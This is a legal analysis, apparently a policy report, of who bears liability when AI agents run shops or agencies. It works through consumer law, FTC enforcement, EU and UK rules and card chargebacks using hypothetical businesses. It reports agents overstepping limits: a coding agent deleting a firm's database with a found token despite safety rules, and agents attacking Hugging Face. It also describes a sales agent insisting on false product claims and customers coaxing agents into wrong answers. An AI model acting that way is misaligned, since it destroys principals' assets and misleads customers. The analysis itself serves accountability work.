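Since May 2024, a business accused of breaking a consumer law that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement, did the act or helped with the violation. California's AB 316, by contrast, applies to claims for harm of any kind. Utah's rule helps against a shop that blames its chatbot, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when no employee saw the chatbot's answer. This matters because the state's main consumer sales statute lists deceptive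 acts, such as misdescribing what a product can do, that a supplier commits "knowingly or intentionally".

Utah could argue that SHOP knew, because SHOP's system held the product specifications. The argument would be plausible if SHOP's database had the right compatibility list and the agent ignored it. If the supplier's list was wrong, or SHOP had none, it is hard to see who at SHOP knew anything. A buyer who proves knowledge can recover $2,000 in an individual suit, but not in a class action.

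### When the owner pays personally

The $65,000 of the buyers' loss that SHOP can't cover would have to come from someone else. Limited liability normally protects the owner, but it doesn't protect people from liability for their own violations, and courts apply the FTC Act to individuals fairly readily. *FTC v. Amy Travel Service*, a 1989 decision of a federal appeals court in Chicago, is the usual starting point. Under it, a court can order an individual to stop if the company broke the law and the individual either took part or had authority to control the company's conduct. For the individual to owe money, the FTC must also prove knowledge.

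The FTC can meet the knowledge requirement by showing that the individual knew the statements were false, was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or was aware of a high probability of fraud and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It does not have to prove that the individual intended to cheat anyone.

Suppose SHOP's owner set up the company from a single prompt, put the agent in charge of the complaints inbox and has not logged in since. The owner can switch the agent off at any time, so authority to control is easy to prove and a court could order the owner to fix the problem. Making the owner pay is harder, because an owner who never looks has no actual knowledge of the adapter answers. Complaints sent to the agent may count as known to the company, but that doesn't make them known to the owner personally.

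The FTC would then have to rely on recklessness or deliberate avoidance, and the outcome would depend largely on what the owner needed to be aware of. SHOP's agent misled buyers in one order out of twenty, so any single answer was probably right, but over 40,000 orders a month it was almost certain to tell some buyers something false. A court could call it reckless to leave such an agent completely unchecked if it considered the business as a whole, but might say the owner had no particular reason to suspect the adapter claim if it considered only that claim. The existing decisions mostly involve people who ran scams, so they don't settle the question.

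The owner's position changes once a warning reaches them, such as a letter from an attorney general or an email from SHOP's card processor. An owner who reads the warning and still refuses to open the complaints inbox is avoiding the truth in the sense the courts mean. Before the warning, an owner who never looks is arguably safer than one who reads the complaints and does nothing, though worse off than one who reads them and turns off the faulty answers. This advantage of not looking is a weakness in the rule, because the easiest way to stay ignorant is to let software read the mail.

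Regulators do sue owners of online shops. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* reports that in October 2026 the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer and its owner over advertised prices that allegedly left out large mandatory fees. In that kind of case, people choose the advertised prices, so the owner will find it harder to plead ignorance than SHOP's owner would.

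### What enforcement has reached

In September 2024 the FTC launched Operation AI Comply, a set of cases against companies that used AI, or claims about AI, to deceive people. Most of the cases since then have concerned "AI washing", meaning false or unsupported marketing claims about an AI product. The law firm DLA Piper counted thirteen such cases filed from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

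In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, another lawyer, Fleischaker (2026), counts more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone. DLA Piper's figure looks more reliable. The FTC (2025) had already listed eight such cases in January 2025, so DLA Piper's figure would mean about five more by May 2026, if both counts use similar definitions. Fleischaker may have assigned the total for the whole period to a single year.

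The case against Air AI came closest to involving an AI-run business. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) describes the FTC's allegation that the company falsely claimed its tool could operate autonomously and let buyers replace staff or avoid hiring them. The buyers were mostly small businesses, and according to the complaint, many never made back what they had paid. The case concerned what people at Air AI said about the tool, so nobody had to decide who was responsible for the tool's own statements.

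The same is true of Workado, which advertised an AI-writing detector as 98.3% accurate when its own tests on non-academic text showed 53.2%. An operator that advertises its sales assistant as reliable without testing it could face this kind of charge. If it makes no such claim, it doesn't fit the pattern of cases so far, even if its agent is wrong just as often.

The FTC has sued at least once over an AI system's behaviour, a kind of case that a count of AI-washing cases excludes by definition. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. The settlement banned the chain from using the technology for surveillance for five years but gave the wrongly accused customers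 no money.

Rite Aid's system only raised alerts, and employees acted on them. No completed FTC case appears to concern an agent that dealt with customers by itself. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, reaches the same conclusion about the cases since September 2024. Nair adds that the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically on agentic AI as of July 2026.

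In December 2025, the FTC also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Mufarrige explains that the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law. This reasoning protects companies that supply a general-purpose tool, but it wouldn't protect SHOP, which used its own agent to talk to its customers.

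### Ferguson's remarks on "rogue" agents

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original Rytr order, spoke about responsibility for AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He also objected to talk of AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield the companies behind them. He thought existing law should be applied first, and new legislation passed only if that law proves inadequate.

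According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Ferguson added that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. Brinsa also describes an incident that doesn't fit that pattern. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the firm's main database in about nine seconds, despite written safety rules. The agent had found an access token that allowed the deletion, and nothing in the system required a person to confirm it.

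SHOP misled its buyers whether the agent followed its instructions or ignored them, so the deception claim doesn't depend on Ferguson being right about the audit trails. Logs matter more for monetary liability, since they can show who knew about the errors and when.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks the chairman's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard requiring companies to keep detailed records of who authorised each task and with what limits. That reads a lot into comments at a conference. Brinsa is more careful and points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. Ferguson had also told Congress in April that the FTC shouldn't be an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

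Five days after the Austin event, a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The investigation followed a large-scale attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the news came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The investigation may eventually address an agent's conduct, but it concerns developers and security, which is very different from a shop giving bad product advice.

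The FTC does not have to prove intent when it acts against misleading sales talk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents at all, a doubt that is reasonable for hacking but much less so for misleading sales talk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents.

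### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive leads to the same result as the American test, with clearer authority on innocent mistakes. A trader misleads if it gives false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. In a 2013 case, an Austrian travel agency's brochure had wrongly advertised hotels as exclusive to the agency, after the hotels broke their promises to it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the brochure was misleading even if the agency had been careful.

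The court went further in 2015, in a case about the Hungarian cable company UPC. UPC had told one customer the wrong end date for a subscription, so the customer paid for longer than necessary. UPC said this was an isolated mistake by a member of staff. The court held that one wrong answer to one consumer was enough, that intent was irrelevant, and that it didn't matter that the customer could have found the right date elsewhere. An AI agent's false answer about an adapter fits this decision almost exactly.

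Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Approved consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of a group of consumers. For serious infringements that authorities in several countries tackle together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries.

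The EU's AI Act adds little protection for buyers like SHOP's. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems that serve as safety components of regulated products or have a listed use, such as education or the administration of justice. Selling adapters is not a listed use. Even for high-risk systems, the main duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

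The United Kingdom has the strongest regulator of the three. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a business has broken consumer law. It can fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, and can require it to compensate customers. The Authority's guidance on AI agents leaves responsibility with the business that uses them. Separately, a buyer misled into a purchase can generally undo it within 90 days and get the price back, without proving that the seller was careless.

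### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the information themselves, and that people generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

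An ordinary search result links to a page that someone else wrote, which the user expects to open and judge. An AI summary rewrites material from several pages into a new text, so Schneier, a security expert, compares Google to a newspaper, which is responsible for its own articles. Once the text is Google's own statement, telling users to check it amounts to asking them to correct Google's work. The tribunal in *Moffatt* had similarly rejected the idea that a customer should check one part of an airline's website against another.

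The argument about what people know is harder to dismiss in the United States, because the FTC's test depends on the reasonable consumer. If everyone learns that chatbots make things up, a seller can argue that a reasonable buyer would have looked up the adapter before paying. It would be strange, though, if operators owed less the worse AI assistants were known to be. SHOP also put the assistant on its website so that buyers would use it to choose products, and presumably sold more as a result, so a court is unlikely to accept that buyers were unreasonable to use it that way. The case would be closer if SHOP had shown the manufacturer's list right next to the answer and the two had disagreed.

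Schneier estimates what the ruling could mean for Google if it stands. With errors in about 10% of summaries and more than five trillion searches a year, Google would produce some 16,000 false summaries a second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, which is not the case, so the true number must be lower. It would still be very large, though most of the errors would harm nobody. SHOP has a weaker excuse than Google because a shop's agent makes mistakes about things people are about to pay for. However, the German decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a higher court could still take a different view.

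### What SHOP's buyers would recover

The FTC would probably never open a case over $120,000. In a settlement that was modest by its standards, it required Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", an AI marketing service that the agency says never existed (FTC, 2026). A complaint from a SHOP buyer would more likely sit in a database until a pattern appeared across many shops.

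Refunds are slow even when the FTC acts and the company can pay. Cleo AI, a cash advance app, agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million over misleading claims about its advances and over subscriptions that were hard to cancel. In October 2026, the agency announced that it was sending consumers more than $15.8 million (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026). They had waited about 18 months after the settlement, on top of the time the investigation took.

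Companies without money are a bigger problem. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators couldn't pay, so the order suspended nearly all of it and left $50,000 for consumers, according to AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*. That is less than 0.3% of the judgment. SHOP's $55,000 would cover 46% of the loss, but split equally, it would give each customer only $27.50. If lawyers in a class action took a third of the fund, each customer would get about $18.

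A buyer who sues alone and early could do better. Small-claims courts often decide within a few months, and a buyer who proves the false answer should get the full $60, perhaps with a state minimum award on top. SHOP's assets would cover only 916 full $60 refunds, but far fewer than 916 buyers would sue, so those who did would probably be paid in full.

If a state attorney general sued on behalf of all 2,000 buyers, anything above $27.50 each would have to come from the owner's own money. For the owner who never looked, the size of that claim could depend on when the first warning arrived. If a letter about the adapters reached the owner after 500 sales, the state would have a good argument for recovering the $90,000 from the 1,500 later sales, and a much weaker one for the $30,000 from the first 500.

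## Card chargebacks against an AI-run seller

A buyer who paid SHOP by card may be able to get the $60 back without going to a court or regulator, even if SHOP has run out of money. The buyer asks the bank that issued the card (the issuer) for a chargeback. If SHOP can't cover it, the bank that handles SHOP's card payments (the acquirer) bears the loss. To limit this risk, acquirers check who owns a business, hold back some of its takings and often make the owner promise to pay if the business can't.

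### How a dispute proceeds

Suppose the AI agent tells a buyer that the adapter fits, and the buyer pays SHOP $60 with a Visa card on 2 March. The adapter arrives on 6 March and doesn't fit. The buyer asks for a refund, the agent insists that it fits, and the buyer contacts the card issuer.

The issuer has to choose a ground from the network's list. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) lists separate grounds for goods that never arrived, goods that are defective or not as described, and misrepresentation. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) also covers the first two.

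"Not as described" suits the adapter best, because the agent said it fit a particular laptop. Quavo's *Misrepresentation 13.5*, a summary of the Visa rule, limits the misrepresentation category to claims that the merchant misrepresented the terms of sale, which fits a hidden subscription better than a plug of the wrong shape. "Not received" would apply if the agent had sold stock that SHOP didn't have.

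A cardholder typically has 120 days to dispute a Visa payment and up to 540 days in some cases, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to merchants. If the period runs from delivery, this buyer has until 4 July. That is enough time for most people, but an agent that promises every week to look into the problem could use up much of it.

The buyer should send the issuer the order confirmation, a screenshot of the chat and proof of the laptop model. Under Visa's rules, a buyer who says the goods were not as described must generally have returned them or tried to. Once the issuer files the dispute, the network moves the $60 from the acquirer to the issuer, and the acquirer takes it out of SHOP's balance.

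SHOP can accept the chargeback or contest it. Visa allows 30 days for a reply, according to SeamlessChex's *Visa chargeback rules*, but the seller usually has less time because its payment firm must process the reply. Adyen, for example, allows 9 days for payments processed locally in the United States and Canada and 18 days elsewhere, according to Chargeflow. A seller that misses the deadline loses the dispute, so an AI agent that nobody has told to watch for dispute notices could lose every case.

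Mastercard adds a first step, asking the merchant to offer a refund or send evidence, and the formal chargeback follows if the merchant doesn't respond (ServiceNow, *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, 2026).

If SHOP contests the Visa dispute, its acquirer sends the evidence to the issuer. The issuer can drop the case or take it to pre-arbitration, where the acquirer can still concede. If neither bank concedes, they can ask Visa to decide, and its decision is final between the two banks. The losing bank pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so few $60 disputes get that far. Most end when one side decides the amount is too small to keep contesting.

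That calculation could change when software writes the replies. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the average cost to a merchant at $128 in outside fees and internal costs, over twice the price of the adapter. The internal costs should be much lower for an AI-run shop, which could contest all 2,000 disputes at little extra expense. Visa is piloting a tool that uses generative AI to draft merchants' replies and estimates the chance of winning. But an agent that was wrong about the adapter may repeat its mistake in the reply, and the issuer will then have to weigh a confidently worded reply against a photograph showing that the plug doesn't fit.

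### What the buyer has to prove

The chargeback depends on whether the goods match the seller's description, so the buyer never has to show who or what wrote the false answer. The seller is the merchant that took the payment. Mastercard (2026), in its *Mastercard Rules*, requires merchants to make it easy for cardholders to understand that the merchant is responsible for the transaction, including delivery, customer service and disputes.

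The autonomy defence is therefore useless here. If SHOP replied that its AI had acted on its own, it would be admitting that the description was wrong, which is the only point in dispute. A seller can instead help its case with evidence that it did not misdescribe the goods. Kount's *Reason Code 13.5*, a guide for merchants facing misrepresentation disputes, starts with that response.

The buyer also doesn't have to prove that SHOP was careless or that its owner knew about the error, but does need evidence of the false statement. A screenshot of the chat is good evidence, but a buyer who ordered through a voice agent may have only their memory of the call. The case is hardest when SHOP's product page lists the right laptops and only the chat was wrong. SHOP will send the bank that page, and a buyer without a screenshot would probably lose. If the buyer has one, the chat's specific answer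 to their question should carry more weight than a general list, but bank staff handling a $60 dispute may not study it closely.

### Legal rights against the issuer

Chargeback rules are part of the contracts between a card network and its banks. Visa says its rules govern the participation of its "financial institution clients" and tells cardholders to take questions about a payment to their issuer. A buyer therefore can't make Visa order a chargeback, and generally can't sue an issuer just for not pursuing one. Some countries give credit card users separate legal rights, which bind the issuer whether or not it can recover the money through the network.

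In the United States, a credit cardholder's right to dispute a charge comes from the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 and Regulation Z, the federal rules that implement it. Under the Act, billing errors include charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

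A complaint about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted is not a billing error. A buyer whose adapter doesn't fit should therefore reject it promptly and say that SHOP agreed to supply one that fits.

The Act also lets a cardholder raise against the issuer most of the claims they have against the seller. It excludes tort claims, so SHOP's buyers could use their warranty claim but not a claim for negligence or deceit. The purchase must have cost more than $50, as the $60 adapter did, and the buyer must first have tried in good faith to settle with the seller.

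Two other conditions cause more trouble. The purchase must have taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the official commentary on Regulation Z leaves the location of an online purchase to state law. A buyer who ordered from home has a fair argument that the purchase happened there, but the card issuer could argue that it happened at the shop's location. The right also covers only what the buyer still owes on the purchase when they first complain, so someone who has paid off the card has nothing left to withhold.

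British credit card users have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The issuer is liable together with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim further losses as well as the price, even after paying off the card. If SHOP's agent recommended a £400 docking station that ruined a laptop, the buyer could claim the cost of the laptop from the issuer. The adapter is too cheap for section 75, and buying two wouldn't help, because the limit applies to each item.

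Neither statute covers ordinary debit card purchases. American law on debit payments deals with unauthorised transfers and bank errors but gives no general right to a refund for unsuitable goods. Visa and Mastercard allow chargebacks on their debit cards, so the network rules matter most to buyers who don't use credit.

### Who pays when SHOP cannot

If all 2,000 buyers win their disputes, the acquirer has to return $120,000. It can take SHOP's $55,000, if no other creditor claims it first, and must then cover the remaining $65,000 itself. Each buyer receives the full $60, rather than the $27.50 that an equal split of SHOP's assets would give.

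The acquirer can't avoid this through its contract with SHOP. Under Mastercard's rules, an acquirer is responsible to Mastercard and the other banks when its merchants break them, and its agreement with a merchant can't limit that responsibility. The seller's bankruptcy doesn't end the buyers' rights either. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice prompted by business failures during the Covid pandemic, let issuers dispute undelivered orders from insolvent sellers for up to 120 days after the last expected delivery date.

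Many small sellers sign up with a payment facilitator, such as Stripe or Square, instead of contracting directly with an acquirer. The facilitator processes payments for many sellers through an acquirer and usually agrees to cover those sellers' chargebacks, so it would bear SHOP's $65,000 shortfall before the acquirer did.

For the acquirer or facilitator, handling SHOP's payments is a bit like lending it money. SHOP may be paid for a sale within days, but the buyer can dispute the charge for months. If the owner has withdrawn the money by then, the payment firm is left with the debt. The firm can protect itself in several ways, most of which require a human being.

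#### Finding the people behind the shop

An acquirer must verify that a seller is a genuine business before signing it up. Mastercard also requires the acquirer to certify that an online seller does business in the country where it claims to be located. A post office box, a web address or the location of a server doesn't count as a business location. A company that consists of an AI agent and a bank account may have trouble meeting this requirement, since it may operate only on a server.

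Mastercard can ask for a written statement about the merchant's location, signed by one of the merchant's senior executives or officers. An AI agent's signature would be worth little, so the merchant needs a person willing to sign.

The merchant must also show customers its name and physical address before they enter their card details. Andon Market's AI agent claimed to own the shop, but with a rule like this, an online buyer should at least be able to see which business is taking the money.

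#### Reserves and personal guarantees

Mastercard lets acquirers withhold part of a merchant's revenue as a reserve against chargebacks. To cover the $65,000 that SHOP can't pay, the acquirer would need to hold back about $1.63 from each of the 40,000 orders in one month. It would have to keep the money for at least four months, until the deadline to dispute had passed for most of the buyers. The reserve also gives buyers who file chargebacks an advantage over those who sue, because the acquirer can use it to pay for chargebacks before SHOP's other creditors can reach it.

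Acquirers also commonly ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee, a promise to pay the company's debts to the acquirer if the company can't. Limited liability doesn't protect an owner who has signed one, because the guarantee makes the owner personally liable. Under such a guarantee, SHOP's acquirer could demand the $65,000 from the owner without proving that the owner knew about the adapters. An owner who never reads complaints may escape a federal deception claim but would still owe the money under the guarantee.

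Some large payment firms sign up small companies online within minutes without requiring a guarantee, and rely instead on reserves and their power to freeze payouts. If these don't cover the chargebacks, the payment firm takes the loss. Even when a firm does get a guarantee, it is worth little if the owner has no savings.

#### Dropping the seller

An acquirer can stop serving a seller it considers too risky, and other acquirers may then refuse the seller too. Mastercard runs a database, MATCH Pro, in which acquirers record merchants they have dropped for reasons such as fraud. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) gives an acquirer five days to add a merchant it drops under one of the network's fraud programmes. Entries normally include the owners' names and last for five years.

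The *Visa Core Rules* (Visa, 2024) similarly allowed Visa to disqualify "a Merchant and/or its principals" for persistently high disputes, under a programme it has since replaced. Recording the owners' names is especially useful against AI-run businesses, because banning a company achieves little if one prompt can create another. An owner whose name is on the list will struggle to accept card payments through the next company.

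### Visa's monitoring programme

The networks also measure how often customers dispute a seller's payments. Visa's main programme is the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), which covers payments made without presenting the card in person, as in online shops. In a fact sheet, Visa (2025) gives the formula:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

The ratio counts payments, so a $60 dispute has the same weight as a $6,000 one. Visa classes a merchant in the United States, Canada, the European Union or Asia-Pacific as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The threshold for the ratio was 2.2% until April 2026. Visa applies this merchant test only when the acquirer's own ratio is below the limits for acquirers.

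Suppose every SHOP order is a Visa sale, nobody reports fraud and all the disputes arrive in one month. If 1,000 buyers dispute their payments, the ratio is 1,000 ÷ 40,000, or 2.5%. That is above 1.5%, but Visa doesn't class SHOP as excessive because SHOP has fewer than 1,500 disputes. If all 2,000 buyers dispute their payments, the ratio is 5% and SHOP meets both conditions.

The minimum count gives smaller sellers a higher percentage limit. SHOP would be classed as excessive only if it reached 1,500 disputes, which is 3.75% of its orders. The 1.5% ratio becomes the stricter condition only above 100,000 transactions a month. A shop with 1,000 orders a month could mislead every customer and still not be classed as excessive, unless fraud reports on the same payments raised its count.

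Whether Visa classes SHOP as excessive also depends on when buyers complain, and they have months to do so. If the 2,000 disputes arrived evenly over four months, SHOP would have 500 a month, a ratio of 1.25%. Visa wouldn't class it as excessive in any of those months, although the number of misled buyers would be the same.

SHOP's acquirer may still act sooner because Visa also monitors acquirers. Visa classifies an acquirer as "Above Standard" when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and as "Excessive" at 0.7%. If SHOP's acquirer handles 4 million online payments a month, 1,000 disputes at SHOP add 0.025 percentage points to the acquirer's ratio. SHOP would then account for a twentieth of the 0.5% limit with only 1% of the acquirer's payments. An acquirer close to that limit has good reason to drop SHOP or demand changes, however Visa classifies SHOP itself.

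The fees are modest by comparison. The charge is $8 for each dispute or fraud report involving a merchant classed as "excessive", according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a notice from the payment firm Checkout.com. Visa starts charging only after more than one breach in 12 months, so SHOP would owe nothing for its first bad month, but a later month with 2,000 disputes could cost $16,000. Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the merchant, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

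SHOP can't lower its ratio by winning disputes. Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) says a dispute still counts if the seller wins it, which is consistent with Visa's formula. However, Visa excludes disputes that the seller resolves through its pre-dispute tools before Visa extracts the data. An agent would therefore do more for SHOP's standing by refunding an unhappy buyer early than by writing 2,000 excellent replies.

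### Mastercard's programme

Mastercard calculates a merchant's chargeback ratio by dividing the number of chargebacks in one month by the number of Mastercard transactions in the month before. Mastercard's public manual defines the ratio, but the thresholds are in a separate manual for banks. Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists the lower tier as 100 to 299 chargebacks and a ratio of 1.5% to 2.99%, and the higher tier as 300 or more chargebacks and a ratio of 3% or more.

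A merchant must meet both the count and the ratio, as PayPal's *Excessive Chargeback Program* also states. Chase's table doesn't cover a merchant with 1,000 chargebacks and a ratio of 2.5%, which has too many chargebacks for the lower tier and too low a ratio for the higher one. Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks* treats the lower tier's figures as minimums, which would put this merchant in the lower tier.

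The table applies each network's rules to SHOP, assuming all its orders use that network's cards and that it also had 40,000 orders the previous month.

| Disputes in one month | Share of orders | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25% | Not excessive | Not excessive |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | Not excessive, because the count is below 1,500 | Excessive, lower tier |
| 2,000 | 5% | Excessive | Excessive, higher tier |

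Mastercard's programme reaches much smaller sellers than Visa's. A shop with about 6,700 orders a month can enter Mastercard's lower tier with 100 chargebacks. To be classed as excessive under Visa's rules, the same shop would need 1,500 fraud reports and disputes, equivalent to more than a fifth of its orders.

A merchant leaves Mastercard's programme after three consecutive months below the thresholds, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*. If the merchant stays in the programme for six months, Mastercard can make the acquirer undergo a risk review and pay for it. This gives the acquirer another reason to drop a small seller that earns it little.

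Mastercard will replace its current monitoring with the Global Merchant Audit Program on 1 April 2027. According to Checkout.com's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026), the new programme will combine fraud and chargebacks, and will look at each seller within a shared merchant account rather than the whole account. This could matter for start-ups that host many AI-run shops, because a shop that misleads its customers could currently be hidden among better ones in the same account. In *GMAP and What Merchants Should Expect in 2027*, ChargebackHelp expects the existing chargeback thresholds to remain at first and the ratio limit to fall between 2029 and 2031.

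Operators may also try to keep their dispute counts below the minimums. Mastercard forbids acquirers to help a merchant do this by spreading its payments over several ID numbers. But someone could set up thirty companies, each with its own AI agent and products, and none might have enough disputes to reach the minimums. It isn't clear that this would break the rule if the companies were really separate businesses. An acquirer that compared the owners' names would notice the pattern, unless the companies used different acquirers.

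### Where chargebacks fail

Chargebacks help only customers who realise that something is wrong. SHOP's buyers find out when they try to plug in the adapter. If the agent had exaggerated how long the adapter would last, many would discover the problem after the deadline to dispute the charge had passed, and others would never know. The monitoring programmes would miss these errors too, because they count complaints and don't test what sellers tell customers.

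Some disputes are false. A customer may claim that a delivered parcel never arrived, or coax the seller's AI agent into a wrong answer and use the screenshot to get free goods. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) reports that Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, but that total doesn't separate false disputes from honest ones. A false dispute still counts towards the seller's VAMP ratio even if the seller wins. AI-run shops should have unusually complete records of what they told each customer, though an issuer may be wary of a log that only the seller controls. If a customer's own AI agent placed the order, it may also be unclear whether the customer authorised it.

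Customers who don't pay by card generally have no chargeback. If a buyer pays SHOP by bank transfer and the adapter doesn't fit, the buyer has no general right to reverse the payment. In the United Kingdom, Visa (2026) has a separate rulebook for payments between bank accounts, so its card rules don't automatically protect people who pay that way. British banks have had to reimburse many victims of transfer fraud since October 2024, but that scheme excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it doesn't cover SHOP's mistake.

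Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, offer even less protection. Once the buyer has sent them directly to SHOP and the transfer is final, no issuer can take them back and no acquirer has to cover the loss. The buyer depends on SHOP's willingness to pay and on its $55,000. An AI agent told to cut payment costs might well offer customers a discount for paying in stablecoins. With a 3% discount, an adapter buyer would save $1.80 but give up the easiest way to recover the other $58.20.

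## When an AI wastes a client's money

A chargeback helps a buyer whose seller misdescribed the goods, but it does little for AGENCY's client, because the advertising platform ran exactly what AGENCY's agent ordered. Someone whose personal AI agent buys the wrong monitor from an honest shop has much the same problem. In both cases the company that was paid did what the agent ordered, so the person who lost money has to claim from whoever supplied the agent, or from a bank.

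### What AGENCY owes its client

AGENCY may promise a result in its contract, such as a certain number of sales. If it doesn't, it still has to do the work with reasonable care and skill. British statutes write this duty into service contracts, and American courts generally imply a similar duty. The client sues for breach of contract, so the limits on negligence claims for pure economic loss don't bar the claim.

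The duty to follow instructions is stricter, because the client doesn't have to prove carelessness. Suppose the client emailed AGENCY on Thursday that it had discontinued the product, and the agent still advertised it on Saturday. AGENCY broke an instruction, whether the agent misread the email or lost track of it.

If the client told nobody that it had discontinued the product, the claim depends on whether AGENCY took reasonable care. A careful agency would look at the product page before spending $50,000, so the client has a good case if its website already showed the product as discontinued. If the website still offered the product for sale, AGENCY could fairly say that the client caused the loss.

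Instructions always leave gaps. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an AI agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the traveller asked for, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller never specified that the connection had to be long enough to make, but could argue that this was implied. A human travel agent who booked that flight would probably have failed to take reasonable care, and there seems to be no good reason to hold an AI-run travel service to a lower standard.

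AGENCY is probably also the client's legal agent if it buys advertising space on the client's behalf and under the client's control. Its software can't be a legal agent, but AGENCY can because it is a company. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, cites a Washington state statute on powers of attorney for an agent's typical duties. The agent must stay within its authority, act loyally and in good faith, and show the care that agents ordinarily show in similar circumstances.

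A legal agent's duty of loyalty means that it can't profit at the client's expense or serve someone else without the client's consent. AGENCY's lost weekend doesn't breach this duty, since AGENCY gained nothing from the mistake. AGENCY would breach it if the platform paid AGENCY a secret commission on its clients' spending and AGENCY had told its AI agent to favour that platform. The client could then generally claim the commission, even if the advertisements had worked well. Trustees and lawyers owe loyalty because of the work they do, but a company that just sells software normally doesn't.

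Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that consumers' AI agents need an enforceable duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns fees from merchants has a conflict of interest the user can't see. Existing law may already cover part of this. People at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought an agent with undisclosed ties to a third party could count as deceptive. But a duty of loyalty wouldn't help much with honest mistakes.

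### Reasonable care when no human did the work

AGENCY will say that it was careful because it chose a good model, tested the agent and wrote sensible instructions. That might defeat a negligence claim by someone who has no contract with it, if the court treats the software as an instrument. A client with a contract has a better argument, because AGENCY promised a careful service and can't get out of that promise by changing who or what does the work. A builder who sends a subcontractor still answers to the homeowner for bad workmanship. So a court can compare the campaign itself with what a competent human agency would have run.

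AGENCY compares badly with a competent media buyer, who checks that the product is on sale and rarely spends a whole budget in one weekend. If the client wanted the $50,000 to last 30 days, a daily limit of $1,700 would have kept the weekend's loss to $3,400.

The comparison works less well for services that no human could offer, such as adjusting ten thousand advertising bids an hour. A court would then have to look at what other suppliers do, such as whether they set spending limits and send alerts. There may be few of them, and their practices may be poor. If AGENCY advertised its agent as more reliable than human staff, the client could try to hold AGENCY to that standard instead.

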